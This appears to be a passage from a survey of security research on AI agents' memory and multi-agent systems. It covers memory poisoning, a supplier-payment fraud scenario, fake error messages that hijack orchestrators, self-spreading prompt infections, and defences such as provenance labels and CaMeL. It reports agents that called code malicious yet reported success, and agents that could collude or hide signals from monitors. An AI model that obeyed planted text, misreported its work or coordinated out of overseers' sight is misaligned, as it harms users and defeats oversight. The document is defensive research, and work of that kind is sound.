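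Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of them planted the false memory on each. The attack therefore works on live products, but this test doesn't measure how often, because they chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. The success rate on Claude's website was 96%, while the larger test found 6.5% for memories about actions.

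### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses, not only researchers, have already tried to write to AI assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on links in email traffic that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 different prompts that companies used to try to get themselves into the assistant's memory. The 31 companies were in finance, health, law and other industries, and one sold security products.

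In a typical case, a web page has a button that offers to summarise the article with AI. The button sends the assistant a prompt containing both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company behind the page as a trusted source. A few of these prompts also include whole passages of advertising. Website owners can get ready-made code for such buttons, which its promoters market as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

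Microsoft counted attempts, but didn't measure how many people clicked the button or how many assistants saved anything. It reports that results varied between products and over time, and that some behaviour others had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked when it checked. Adding the button costs a company almost nothing, so even a small chance of success makes it worthwhile. The effect could also go beyond the company's own marketing, because an assistant that trusts everything on a site also trusts the comments strangers leave there.

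These links are a problem for label schemes that trust the user's own messages. Someone else wrote the prompt, as with pasted text, but here the user may never have read it. To treat the resulting memory as untrusted months later, the software would have to record that the prompt came from a link and keep that record with the memory.

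## Keeping stored memory trustworthy and repairing it

Keeping a note's origin with it is only part of securing a memory. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, set five requirements for a secure memory:

- Only authorised sources can add or change records.
- Every record shows where it came from.
- A search returns only records that the person behind it may see.
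- The system can return to an earlier good state.
- Someone can check that deleted data has really gone.

Ding and colleagues also ask when a stored record should be allowed to influence an action. For example, a saved account number may be good enough to answer a question about a supplier but not to pay an invoice. They sorted 435 works on long-running agents and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing it, undoing it or giving it up.

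### Rules for what may be written

Dash and colleagues think the simplest first line of defence is precise rules about what an agent may store. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested such rules in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, using an office assistant that reads its owner's email and calendar invitations. Their attack, GhostWriter, resembles the supplier fraud. For example, an attacker sends an email saying that a colleague has a new address, the assistant saves the claim, and the owner's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker.

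Researchers wrote 16 attacks and tried them on five memory designs with four language models. On average, the agents stored the hostile content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks instead of facts, acted on it least often, in 28% to 63% of cases depending on the model. Its design made this attack harder, but ExpeL still followed 92% of ordinary injected commands.

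Injection detectors helped little. PromptArmor caught 85% of the payloads written as commands but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none.

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, checks a record before saving it and can check it again at retrieval. It has three write policies. The loosest asks a language model whether the record will be useful. In the middle one, the model scores the record's usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, origin $o$ and type $t$ from 0 to 1, and ordinary code computes

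$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

The system saves the record if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. An instruction has type 1.0 and an untrusted email has origin 0.2, so an instruction from such an email gets $V = 0.8$ and the system rejects it. But a fact has type 0, so its $V$ is zero whatever its source. If the model rates the fraudster's account number as essential, $U$ is at least 0.6 and the system saves the number.

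The strictest policy covers this case better. A model assesses the record on seven questions, and a bad score on whether it could change the agent's behaviour is enough to reject it. A second model then looks for signs that hostile text manipulated the first. This policy let through an average of 15% of the attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the format.

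With the retrieval check added, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the three stronger models, and 20% on Llama. The agents became only slightly less useful. On A-Mem, one of the five memory designs, the F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer matches a reference, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The test included genuine changes such as extended deadlines, so the agents didn't keep their scores just by recalling facts that never changed.

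However, the attackers didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition. The memories also covered only five simulated working days.

### Why source labels decay

A system that rejects every statement from outsiders would store little about its owner's suppliers. If it saves some of these statements, it needs to store each one with its source. That is easy while each record has one source, but memory systems also summarise, and a summary can merge records from different sources.

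Suppose 5% of an assistant's records are untrusted, and a summary draws on 20 records chosen independently. The probability that none of them is untrusted is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Under strict labelling, in which one untrusted source makes the result untrusted, about 64% of such summaries would be untrusted. An annual overview built from five of these summaries draws on 100 records, so its probability of being trusted is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

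The records in a real summary aren't selected independently. Strangers' emails probably cluster around certain subjects, which would leave more summaries entirely clean and others full of untrusted material. This clustering doesn't help the owner much, because a summary about a supplier draws on exactly the emails that a fraudster would imitate.

A summary can also lose information that a trust label doesn't capture, such as how sure the original speaker was. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment called PASB, in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. Some of the stored notes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, agents relied on the claim less.

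One way to slow the decay is to store each fact separately with its source and generate summaries only when someone needs them. This takes more storage and computation, and it doesn't work for a procedure the agent has learned from many tasks.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try instead to keep only the sources that mattered. Their system links each new record to the records that were in the model's context when it wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the older record influenced the new one. Let $r(c)$ be the risk level of record $c$, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, let $P_c$ be its parents, and let $w(p,c)$ be the weight of the link from parent $p$. Then

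$$r(c) = \max_{p \in P_c,\; w(p,c) > \tau} r(p)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link on the path has a weight above $\tau$.

The proof depends on the weights being right. These can come from a second language model, from measurements of attention in an open model, or from a simple rule that gives every retrieved record a weight of 1, which is equivalent to strict labelling. With the other methods, weights may fall as a claim passes through more rewrites. In one of Ouyang and Hou's test schedules, the first link has weight 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times the one before. The fifth link has weight $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, so a threshold of 0.3 would lose the label at that step. They recommend a threshold of 0.10 or less for chains of five.

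By default, the system treats the new record as trusted if no link passes the threshold. This is the more dangerous choice for security, because an attacker can remove the untrusted label by getting the second model to underrate every link. Ouyang and Hou call the default conservative, but they acknowledge this risk and let operators reverse the default, which marks more harmless records as untrusted.

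### What a signature on a record proves

MemLineage also signs every record with the private key of the user, tool or agent that wrote it. It then adds a hash of the record to a tamper-evident log. The log combines all the hashes into one short value, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of that value can detect a later change to the history. Deletions are also logged, so an intruder can't remove a record without leaving a trace.

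As with signed tool descriptions, none of this shows that the content is true. When the assistant saves a note from the fraudster's email, it signs the false account number with its own key.

Ouyang and Hou demonstrated the difference with three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped an attacker who wrote records without a registered key, but failed against the other two attacks, in which hostile content arrived through a permitted route or the agent summarised hostile content. Adding the links between records stopped all three. Because the script fixed the behaviour of the attacker and the agent, the results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. The full system also used the simple rule that counts every retrieved record, so the results don't show that the more selective weights are safe.

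### What a retrieved record may authorise

Strict labels make an agent less useful, but the loss is smaller if they restrict only what the agent does with a record. MemLineage lets the agent read untrusted records and answer questions from them, but checks them before a sensitive tool call. Its policy specifies which sources may supply each argument of that call. For example, the recipient of a payment may come from a trusted bill or a new user request, but not from an outsider's to-do item.

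If an argument has an unauthorised source, the system can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also replace the argument with a value from an authorised source. In the supplier fraud, it would put the account number on record into the payment call and log the change. If it had no trusted account number, it would refuse the call.

Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage on six AgentDojo banking cases with planted attacks. Without the defence, one attack succeeded and the agent completed two of the six user tasks. With it, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed four tasks when MemLineage refused suspicious calls and five when it replaced their arguments. When the agent was set up to trust instructions in tool results, all six attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it.

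They also tested a hostile document that the agent summarised in one session and recalled in the next. With gpt-5.3-codex, the agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without MemLineage and in none with it, although the 95% confidence interval for the defended agent extends to 16%. In the banking cases, the trusted bill details came from the benchmark's answers. A real business would need a reliable source for them, such as invoice records from its bank.

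*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests two simpler defences at a larger scale, with 360 attack runs for each. Attacks still succeeded 88.9% of the time when a language model judged the retrieved text. They succeeded 11.1% of the time with a memory sandbox, which Ouyang and Hou describe as working by removing recall. With either defence, the assistant completed all the harmless tasks in runs without an attack. Still, if the assistant couldn't recall old notes, an owner whose work depends on them would lose much of the benefit of its memory.

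### Comparing memories with each other

A system that doesn't know a record's source can still check whether the record agrees with related ones. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) proposes this check because many poisoned records look harmless on their own. It cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries.

When a request arrives, A-MemGuard retrieves several memories and prompts the model to reason from each one separately. It reduces each answer to a chain of steps and discards the memories whose chains differ too much from the rest. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons". Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard compares the plan with these lessons and prompts a revision if the plan is similar to any of them.

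Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95% in their main result, and by more than 60% for attacks that enter through ordinary interactions and reinforce themselves. It also kept the highest accuracy on harmless tasks among the defences they compared. But they assume only a small share of the memory is malicious.

An attacker can target that assumption. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker adds enough consistent forgeries to form a majority. The assistant's own records of payments to the fraudster could add to that majority.

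Checking a record by comparison also requires comparable records. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard to a different kind of memory, had to skip the check when there was only one record. Torres and colleagues argue that the method doesn't apply to memories of plain facts, which don't have comparable chains of reasoning. And if the supplier really has changed banks, a majority vote would discard the correct new record because it disagrees with all the old ones.

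Reasoning from every memory takes time. *MIND* (2026), a lighter filter, took about 23 seconds per task on a question-answering test, 70.4% less than A-MemGuard. It reduced two measures of attack success from 46.7% to 19.6% and from 72.8% to 33.9%, but many attacks still succeeded. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* instead checks the records' metadata for signs of coordination, because metadata may reveal a group of planted entries even when their content looks normal.

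These filters clean what the model is about to read. Unless another part of the system removes the bad record from storage, the filters have to catch it again at the next request.

### A second memory for security

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, keep a separate set of notes about risk. The idea comes from processors that store a protected copy of the addresses a program should return to. In their system, ShadowMem, a small language model updates the notes at each step and then judges the agent's next action:

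$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad d_t = J(a_t \mid m_t)$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the latest exchange, $m_t$ the security notes, $a_t$ the proposed action and $d_t$ the decision to approve or reject that action. The agent never reads the notes. If a user asks the agent to find a confidential document, look up an outsider and then send an email, the notes connect the three requests, each of which looks routine alone.

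ShadowMem reduced attack success from 100% to 8.3% against malicious users who split a harmful task into such steps. The agent still completed 17 of the 18 harmless tasks held out for the test (94.4%). Training was essential, because an untrained version stopped every attack by rejecting everything. ShadowMem also reduced the success of injections spread over several tool results from 93–98% to zero on three agent models, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

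An attacker who could read the notes and the reasons for each rejection, and who used a strong model to revise the attack, succeeded 25.0% of the time. In one successful attack, the attacker asked the agent to delete a confidential document, explaining in advance that it was an outdated copy, that the approved version was safe elsewhere and that two colleagues' access was left over. ShadowMem accepted the explanation because nothing in the session contradicted it. It could accept a false claim about a bank account for the same reason.

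Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from their threat model, so these results don't show that ShadowMem protects an agent's long-term memory. A version that kept its notes between sessions might connect an email in March with a payment in May, but those notes would be another persistent memory that an attacker could try to influence.

### Deleting a record and what came from it

No defence so far stops everything, so owners also need a way to repair a memory after an attack. Suppose the fraudster's email produced a record of the new account. The assistant later used that record and 19 others to write a summary of the firm's suppliers, then used the summary to write a procedure for paying invoices:

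$$\text{email} \to \text{record} \to \text{summary} \to \text{procedure}$$

The owner discovers the fraud and deletes the record. The account number is still in the summary and the procedure, so the next payment may go to the fraudster anyway.

Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues on agents that learn new skills from older ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. The second method relied on perfect knowledge of which skills descended from which, which a real system would have to get from its own records.

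A log that could support such a repair would need to hold, for every record:

- an identifier, the writer, the time and the original source;
- everything in the model's context at the time of writing, or at least a reference to it;
- the records it was derived from, including later edits and merges;
- the model and instructions that produced it, so that the system can produce it again;
- any copies sent to other tools or agents, and any actions that relied on it.

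MemLineage's records contain many of these items, including the writer, the parents, and fingerprints of the source and context. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved text is the right one, but nobody can recover the text from it.

With a complete log, the system could delete the record, rewrite the summary from the other 19 records, and then rebuild the procedure. The new versions might differ from the old ones in other ways, because a language model doesn't always produce the same text twice.

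The log also needs a rule for what counts as a descendant. If the rule includes everything the model wrote after reading the email, one repair could remove much of the memory. If it includes only strong links, the repair may miss a summary that contains the false number. Labelling has the same difficulty, but a mistake in repair either destroys good records or leaves bad ones in place.

### Rolling back to a snapshot

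Restoring a copy of the whole memory from before the email arrived removes the record, the summary and the procedure without anyone having to trace them, but it also removes everything legitimate saved since then. If the assistant saves 20 records a day and the owner notices the fraud after six weeks, the rollback discards 840 records to remove three.

The system could reprocess the missing six weeks without the hostile email, but only if it had kept all the original inputs and the owner had identified every hostile one. If the fraudster had sent a second email that the owner missed, the system would store the false account again.

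A rollback can also restore a permission that the owner has since withdrawn or personal data that a customer has asked the firm to erase. Lin and colleagues point out that recovery can conflict with a later erasure request. The system would need to keep a list of withdrawals and erasures outside the snapshot so that it could reapply them after restoring it. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new attack surface, and an attacker who could trigger one might use it to bring back an old permission.

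### Keeping stored data private

An attacker may want to read the memory rather than change it. In an extraction attack, the attacker asks questions designed to make the agent reveal its stored records. If each question retrieves at most $k$ records, $n$ questions can expose at most $nk$ of them, so the attacker tries to make each question retrieve records that earlier questions did not.

Membership inference has a smaller aim, which is to find out whether a particular record is in the memory. For instance, a clinic's assistant might answer in more detail when it has a record of the person in the question, and that alone could reveal that the person is a patient. The usual measure of success is

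$$\mathrm{Adv} = P(\text{attacker answers yes} \mid \text{record present}) - P(\text{attacker answers yes} \mid \text{record absent})$$

It is 0 for an attacker who can only guess and 1 for one who is always right. Instructing an assistant not to quote its records doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker needs only a detectable difference between the answers.

When several people share an agent, the most direct protection is to have ordinary code limit each search to records that the current user may read, so that other users' private records never reach the model. If the system instead searches everything and asks the model to withhold what the user shouldn't see, confidentiality depends on the model's judgement. Limiting searches by user also blocks attacks such as MINJA, in which one user plants records for another user's searches to retrieve.

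Keeping customers' data separate is harder when an agent learns from all of them. A procedure based on many customers' cases may contain a detail from one of them. Under strict rules, only people entitled to see every case behind the procedure could read it, and in practice there may be no such people.

Some systems also save part of the model's internal state to avoid processing the same text again. Lin and colleagues describe a study, R²ECAP, which found that an agent may decide differently when it reuses saved state than when it computes that state afresh from the same visible text. The saved state carries information from the context in which the model created it, which a check of the text alone would miss.

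*MemPot*, which describes defences against extraction as lacking, adds decoy records to the memory. It optimises them so that an attacker's questions are likely to retrieve them while ordinary users' questions are not. It then uses a sequential test, which adds up the evidence after each question and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If $x_i$ records whether question $i$ retrieved a decoy, the total is

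$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{attacker})}{P(x_i \mid \text{ordinary user})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that decoys turn up for 30% of an attacker's questions and 1% of ordinary ones. Each decoy adds 3.4 to the total, and each question without one subtracts about 0.35. With a limit of 4.6, which corresponds to error rates of about 1%, two decoys in the first eight questions would raise the alarm. By then the attacker may already have seen several real records. The method suits detecting attacks that need many questions, but someone who wants a single fact may get it before enough evidence accumulates.

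### Checking that deleted data has gone

Someone who asks for a record to be deleted wants to know that it is gone from the database, which is easy to check, and that it no longer affects the agent. A strict standard for this, similar to one used in research on removing data from trained models, requires the agent to behave as if it had built its memory without the record. Rebuilding the memory for comparison would be impractical for most operators, and even then they would have to compare the probabilities of different answers rather than single answers.

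An auditor can instead ask the agent many questions and look for traces of the deleted information. If $n$ randomly chosen questions reveal nothing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such questions that would reveal something is about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 questions. The limit applies only to the kind of questions the auditor sampled, and an attacker would choose different ones.

The auditor also needs to know where to look, because copies may remain in summaries, procedures, saved model state and backups. The auditor can search text, but the memory in MemT-1.0, a design that Lin and colleagues describe, is a matrix of numbers that changes with each update. The matrix contains no separate record to delete, so correcting a fact requires evidence of which updates affect later recall of that fact.

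## Trust between agents

A false record can affect more than the agent that stored it, because agents send each other messages. Suppose the owner's assistant, instead of making payments itself, asks a bookkeeping agent with access to the bank to pay this week's invoices. The bookkeeping agent then asks the supplier's billing agent to confirm what the firm owes. Each agent that receives a message needs to know who sent it, on whose behalf, with what authority, and whether the content is the sender's own or copied from an untrusted source.

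| Message | Who is speaking | For whom | With what authority | Where the content may come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to assistant | The owner | The owner | Anything the owner may do | The owner's own words, or pasted text |
| Assistant to bookkeeping agent | The assistant | The owner | Paying this week's invoices | The owner's request, old notes, strangers' emails |
| Bookkeeping agent to billing agent | The bookkeeping agent | The owner's firm | Asking about the firm's own invoices | The firm's accounts and the assistant's message |
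| Billing agent's reply | The billing agent | The supplier | Stating how much the firm owes | The supplier's records, or anything else that agent has read |

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) writes such a request as

$$q = (i, a, c, t, \pi), \qquad \pi = (v_0, v_1, \dots, v_k = i)$$

Agent $i$ asks to perform operation $a$ in context $c$ at time $t$, relying on a chain of delegations $\pi$. The chain matters because an agent may work for several people. If the accountant lets the bookkeeping agent pay salaries and the owner lets it pay invoices, the agent must not use the accountant's permission to carry out a request from the owner's assistant. The firm's delegation policy determines which chain supports a request, regardless of what the agent claims.

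Authentication establishes only who sent a message. As with signed memory records, a valid signature doesn't show that the content is true, and an assistant that has followed instructions in a hostile email still signs its messages with its real key. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) notes that an authenticated message may still contain malicious instructions, and proposes that the receiver keep the verified origin attached to the content and check that origin before any protected operation.

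### Two acceptable agents, one unsafe pair

The firm could try to protect itself by splitting the work between a mail agent, which reads strangers' email but cannot make payments, and a payment agent, which can make payments but never reads email. Each agent could satisfy the Rule of Two, and a careful reviewer might approve both.

Then the mail agent finds the fraudster's email and tells the payment agent that the supplier has changed banks. The payment agent receives a correctly signed message from inside the firm and pays the new account. Together the agents can do what the firm wanted to prevent:

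$$\text{stranger's email} \to \text{mail agent} \to \text{payment agent} \to \text{bank}$$

Reviewers have to trace every route from an untrusted source to a consequential tool, including routes that pass through several agents. They won't find these if they look at one agent at a time.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows the same failure in agents that each have a strong defence. Its three agents each ran CaMeL, a defence in which a planning model writes a fixed program before any untrusted data arrives. One agent, the orchestrator, divided the task between a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

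The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans because their planning models never saw the database text. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next.

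A short proof extends the result to any hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted text. It assumes that users can ask for any ordinary sequence of calls. If the agent with that tool has a subordinate, some request will make it include the tool's output in an instruction to that subordinate. If the agent has only a superior, some request will make the superior call the agent twice and base the second instruction on the first answer. In either case, untrusted text shapes an agent's plan. The proof shows that such requests exist, but not how often users make them.

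The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiver's planning model reads the instruction but not the values. The interpreter is supposed to refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it sends each value with its provenance label. To test this, the researchers divided the tools in AgentDojo among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

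| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

When each agent ran CaMeL, every attack that still succeeded was a case of boundary laundering. Securing the agents individually removed nearly all the successes, so individual defences are worth having. The remaining 0.2% matters because the attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, and a determined attacker could target this route deliberately. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that it would resist stronger attacks.

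CaMeL itself also caused most of the loss in usefulness. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

In the supplier fraud, multi-CaMeL would pass the payment agent the new account number as a value, so the email could not give that agent new instructions. As with CaMeL on a single agent, the payment could still go to that account unless a policy on the payment tool blocked it. The tests used no such policies, but the payment agent could apply one, because the number arrives with its label.

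Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can leave a value tagged as trusted even though an untrusted condition influenced it. Multi-CaMeL also has this gap, and it covers only tree-shaped hierarchies of agents. Agents that message each other as equals, share a memory or call each other in a loop may have no clear boundary at which to separate instructions from data.

### When an error report becomes an order

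Orchestrators are also vulnerable because they act on progress reports. When a specialist reports an error, a capable orchestrator looks for another way to finish the task. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes control-flow hijacking, an attack that exploits this behavior.

An attacker writes a file or web page containing a false error message, which says that the file is protected and must be run as a program to see its contents. When a user asks the system to open it, the agent that reads files returns the message as its result. The orchestrator treats the message as a real error and has another agent run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

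Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, in five configurations. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, although only the OpenAI models worked with CrewAI. They tested each model in each compatible configuration with two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error message, ten times each. With a hostile web page, they report average success rates between 45% and 64%, depending on the configuration. Their figures for individual models average somewhat higher, between about 49% and 77%. Established injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time in the four configurations where they were tested.

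GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it directly, but inside multi-agent systems it did so in 58% to 90% of runs with a hostile web page.

An individual agent's refusal did not reliably stop the attack. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent wrote in its code that the program was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator.

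These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The underlying weakness is harder to remove, because an orchestrator that ignored error reports would be of little use. In the supplier case, the fraudster could disguise the email as a bank's notice that a payment had failed because the old account was closed. The mail agent would report the failure, and the orchestrator might arrange a second payment to the new account.

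### One agent or several

It remains unclear whether dividing a task among agents makes attacks more likely to succeed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports attack rates for teams of agents but not for single agents, so it compares the two only on usefulness. Without attacks or defences, five models completed an average of 71.0% of AgentDojo's tasks as single agents and 71.7% when a team of agents shared the tools.

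*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests attacks on single-agent and multi-agent versions of robot tasks. On the easiest task, with no attack, a single agent succeeded in 70% of runs and a group in 40%. But the group had only five runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from about 5% to 85%. The paper's multi-agent attack experiments also used five runs per condition, too few to compare groups reliably with single agents.

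Dividing work among models can make a system more secure or less. The dual-LLM pattern helps because the model that reads untrusted text has no tools, and its answers stay labelled as untrusted. Agents that exchange ordinary sentences lose those labels, and each extra agent adds another place where an outsider's text can be mistaken for a request from another agent.

### How an injection spreads

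An injected prompt can also include instructions to pass it on to other agents. Lee and Tiwari named this prompt infection in 2024. According to Triedman and colleagues, prompt infection led multi-agent systems using GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues created a similar self-copying prompt, Morris II, for a simulated company in which each email program had an assistant. Its success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old messages.

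The network matters as well. Suppose an infected agent reaches $m$ others, and each becomes infected with probability $p$. On average, one infection then causes

$$R = mp$$

new ones. The infection tends to die out if $R$ is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. In this simple model, which ignores repeated contact, an agent that writes to four colleagues must infect more than 25% of them for the infection to grow. If the agent posts in a channel that 50 others read, anything over 2% is enough. A defence that looks good in a small team may therefore fail in a large shared channel.

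*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between agents and persists across sessions. The victim's model copies the hostile text into a configuration file, which the software loads into the system prompt at the start of every session. The infected agent then sends the text to other agents, and can keep trying over several turns if the first attempt fails. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that how useful an agent is for spreading an attack depends on where the hostile text appears in its context. It adds that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one in these systems, because reading can change a language model's behaviour. Traditional integrity rules concentrate on who may change a file.

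People have also tried to manipulate agents this way outside the laboratory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. One actor made 60 duplicate posts. The count does not show how many agents obeyed.

An attack that succeeds against one agent does not always spread to others. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a small group-chat test in which one agent revealed a secret but the other two did not repeat it. In another test, with an orchestrator and specialist agents, a prompt failed in all five runs when the attacker sent it once but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times.

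*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents and reduced injection success from 31.2% to 4.2% with four architectural defences. Even at the lower rate, 17 independent attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Agents that check each other

A firm might add a second agent to check payments. If each agent misses a fraudulent invoice 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. But if both run the same model and are deceived by the same invoices, the rate stays close to 10%. Reid and colleagues list shared models as a risk factor, along with agents' tendency to conform to an apparent consensus.

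A second opinion also has to affect the decision. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator had to consult two subagents about restoring a memory file from a backup. The first subagent's report showed that the backup contained an instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator passed the content to the second subagent anyway, which saved the instruction to memory and deleted the file. No agent checked the instruction independently. This is a single case, but it shows that an orchestrator can receive the evidence and still go ahead.

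Agents can also coordinate against people's interests without an outside attacker. Pricing agents might openly discuss a common price, which a log of their messages would reveal. They might also learn from each other's prices that undercutting is unprofitable, without exchanging any messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but researchers have produced similar behaviour with language models in simulations.

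Agents could also hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4o agents playing repeated two-player games developed the kind of signalling strategies that hidden communication would require. This is weaker evidence than finding hidden collusion in a real market would be.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured messages, which leave agents less room to agree on anything else, and monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions across the whole group. They warn against training agents to avoid detection by a message monitor, since this could encourage coordination that the monitor cannot pick up. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a large scale. A firm that monitors only approved channels may therefore miss some messages.

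### What identity schemes provide

MCP connects agents to tools, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects them to each other. Other schemes handle identity and delegation. The table draws on *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026).

| Scheme | What it provides |
|---|---|
| A2A | Requirements for authentication and authorisation between agents |
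| W3C identifiers and verifiable credentials | Building blocks for identity claims across a single hop |
| SPIFFE | Identities for running programs |
| AIP | A permission token to which agents can add entries but from which they cannot remove any |
| Human Delegation Provenance protocol | A signed record that traces each hop back to a person's authorisation and its stated scope |
| IETF agent-auditing architecture | A record of each transfer of authority |

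These schemes can show who sent a message, for whom, and with what permission, but not whether the sender wrote the content or copied it from a hostile page. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* proposes signing the exact text an agent releases. This would help an investigator identify the agent that released a false account number. The paper leaves it to information-flow control to handle agents whose behaviour an attacker has compromised.

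The bookkeeping agent also has to find the right billing agent. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, list agent registration and discovery among four areas that an open network must secure. A fraudster could register an agent under a name similar to the supplier's, and its signatures would be valid for that name.

Companies' existing systems for logging in people and programs fit agents poorly. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that standards such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal. The bookkeeping agent is unpredictable and does not act only for itself.

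In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, and outlines a project to adapt existing access systems to them (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a talk due in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project has not yet produced finished guidance for firms to apply.

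### Narrowing authority and taking it back

The most concrete proposal for delegation is a narrow, temporary credential. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), an orchestrator gives each specialist a token that covers only its part of the task, in place of a broad, permanent login. If $A_j$ is the set of actions that agent $j$ in the chain may take for this task, then

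$$A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq \dots \supseteq A_k$$

The owner might let the assistant arrange supplier payments of up to $5,000. The assistant could then let the bookkeeping agent pay one $400 invoice and let the supplier's billing agent only look up that invoice's status. An attacker who took over the billing agent could not use its token to order a payment.

As with Progent's policies, narrowing a token's permissions limits the damage but doesn't make the remaining permission correct. If the fraudster's email has already deceived the assistant, the assistant may issue a token for one payment of $400 to the fraudster's account. The permitted account has to come from the owner or a trusted supplier record, and it has to be set before any agent reads the email.

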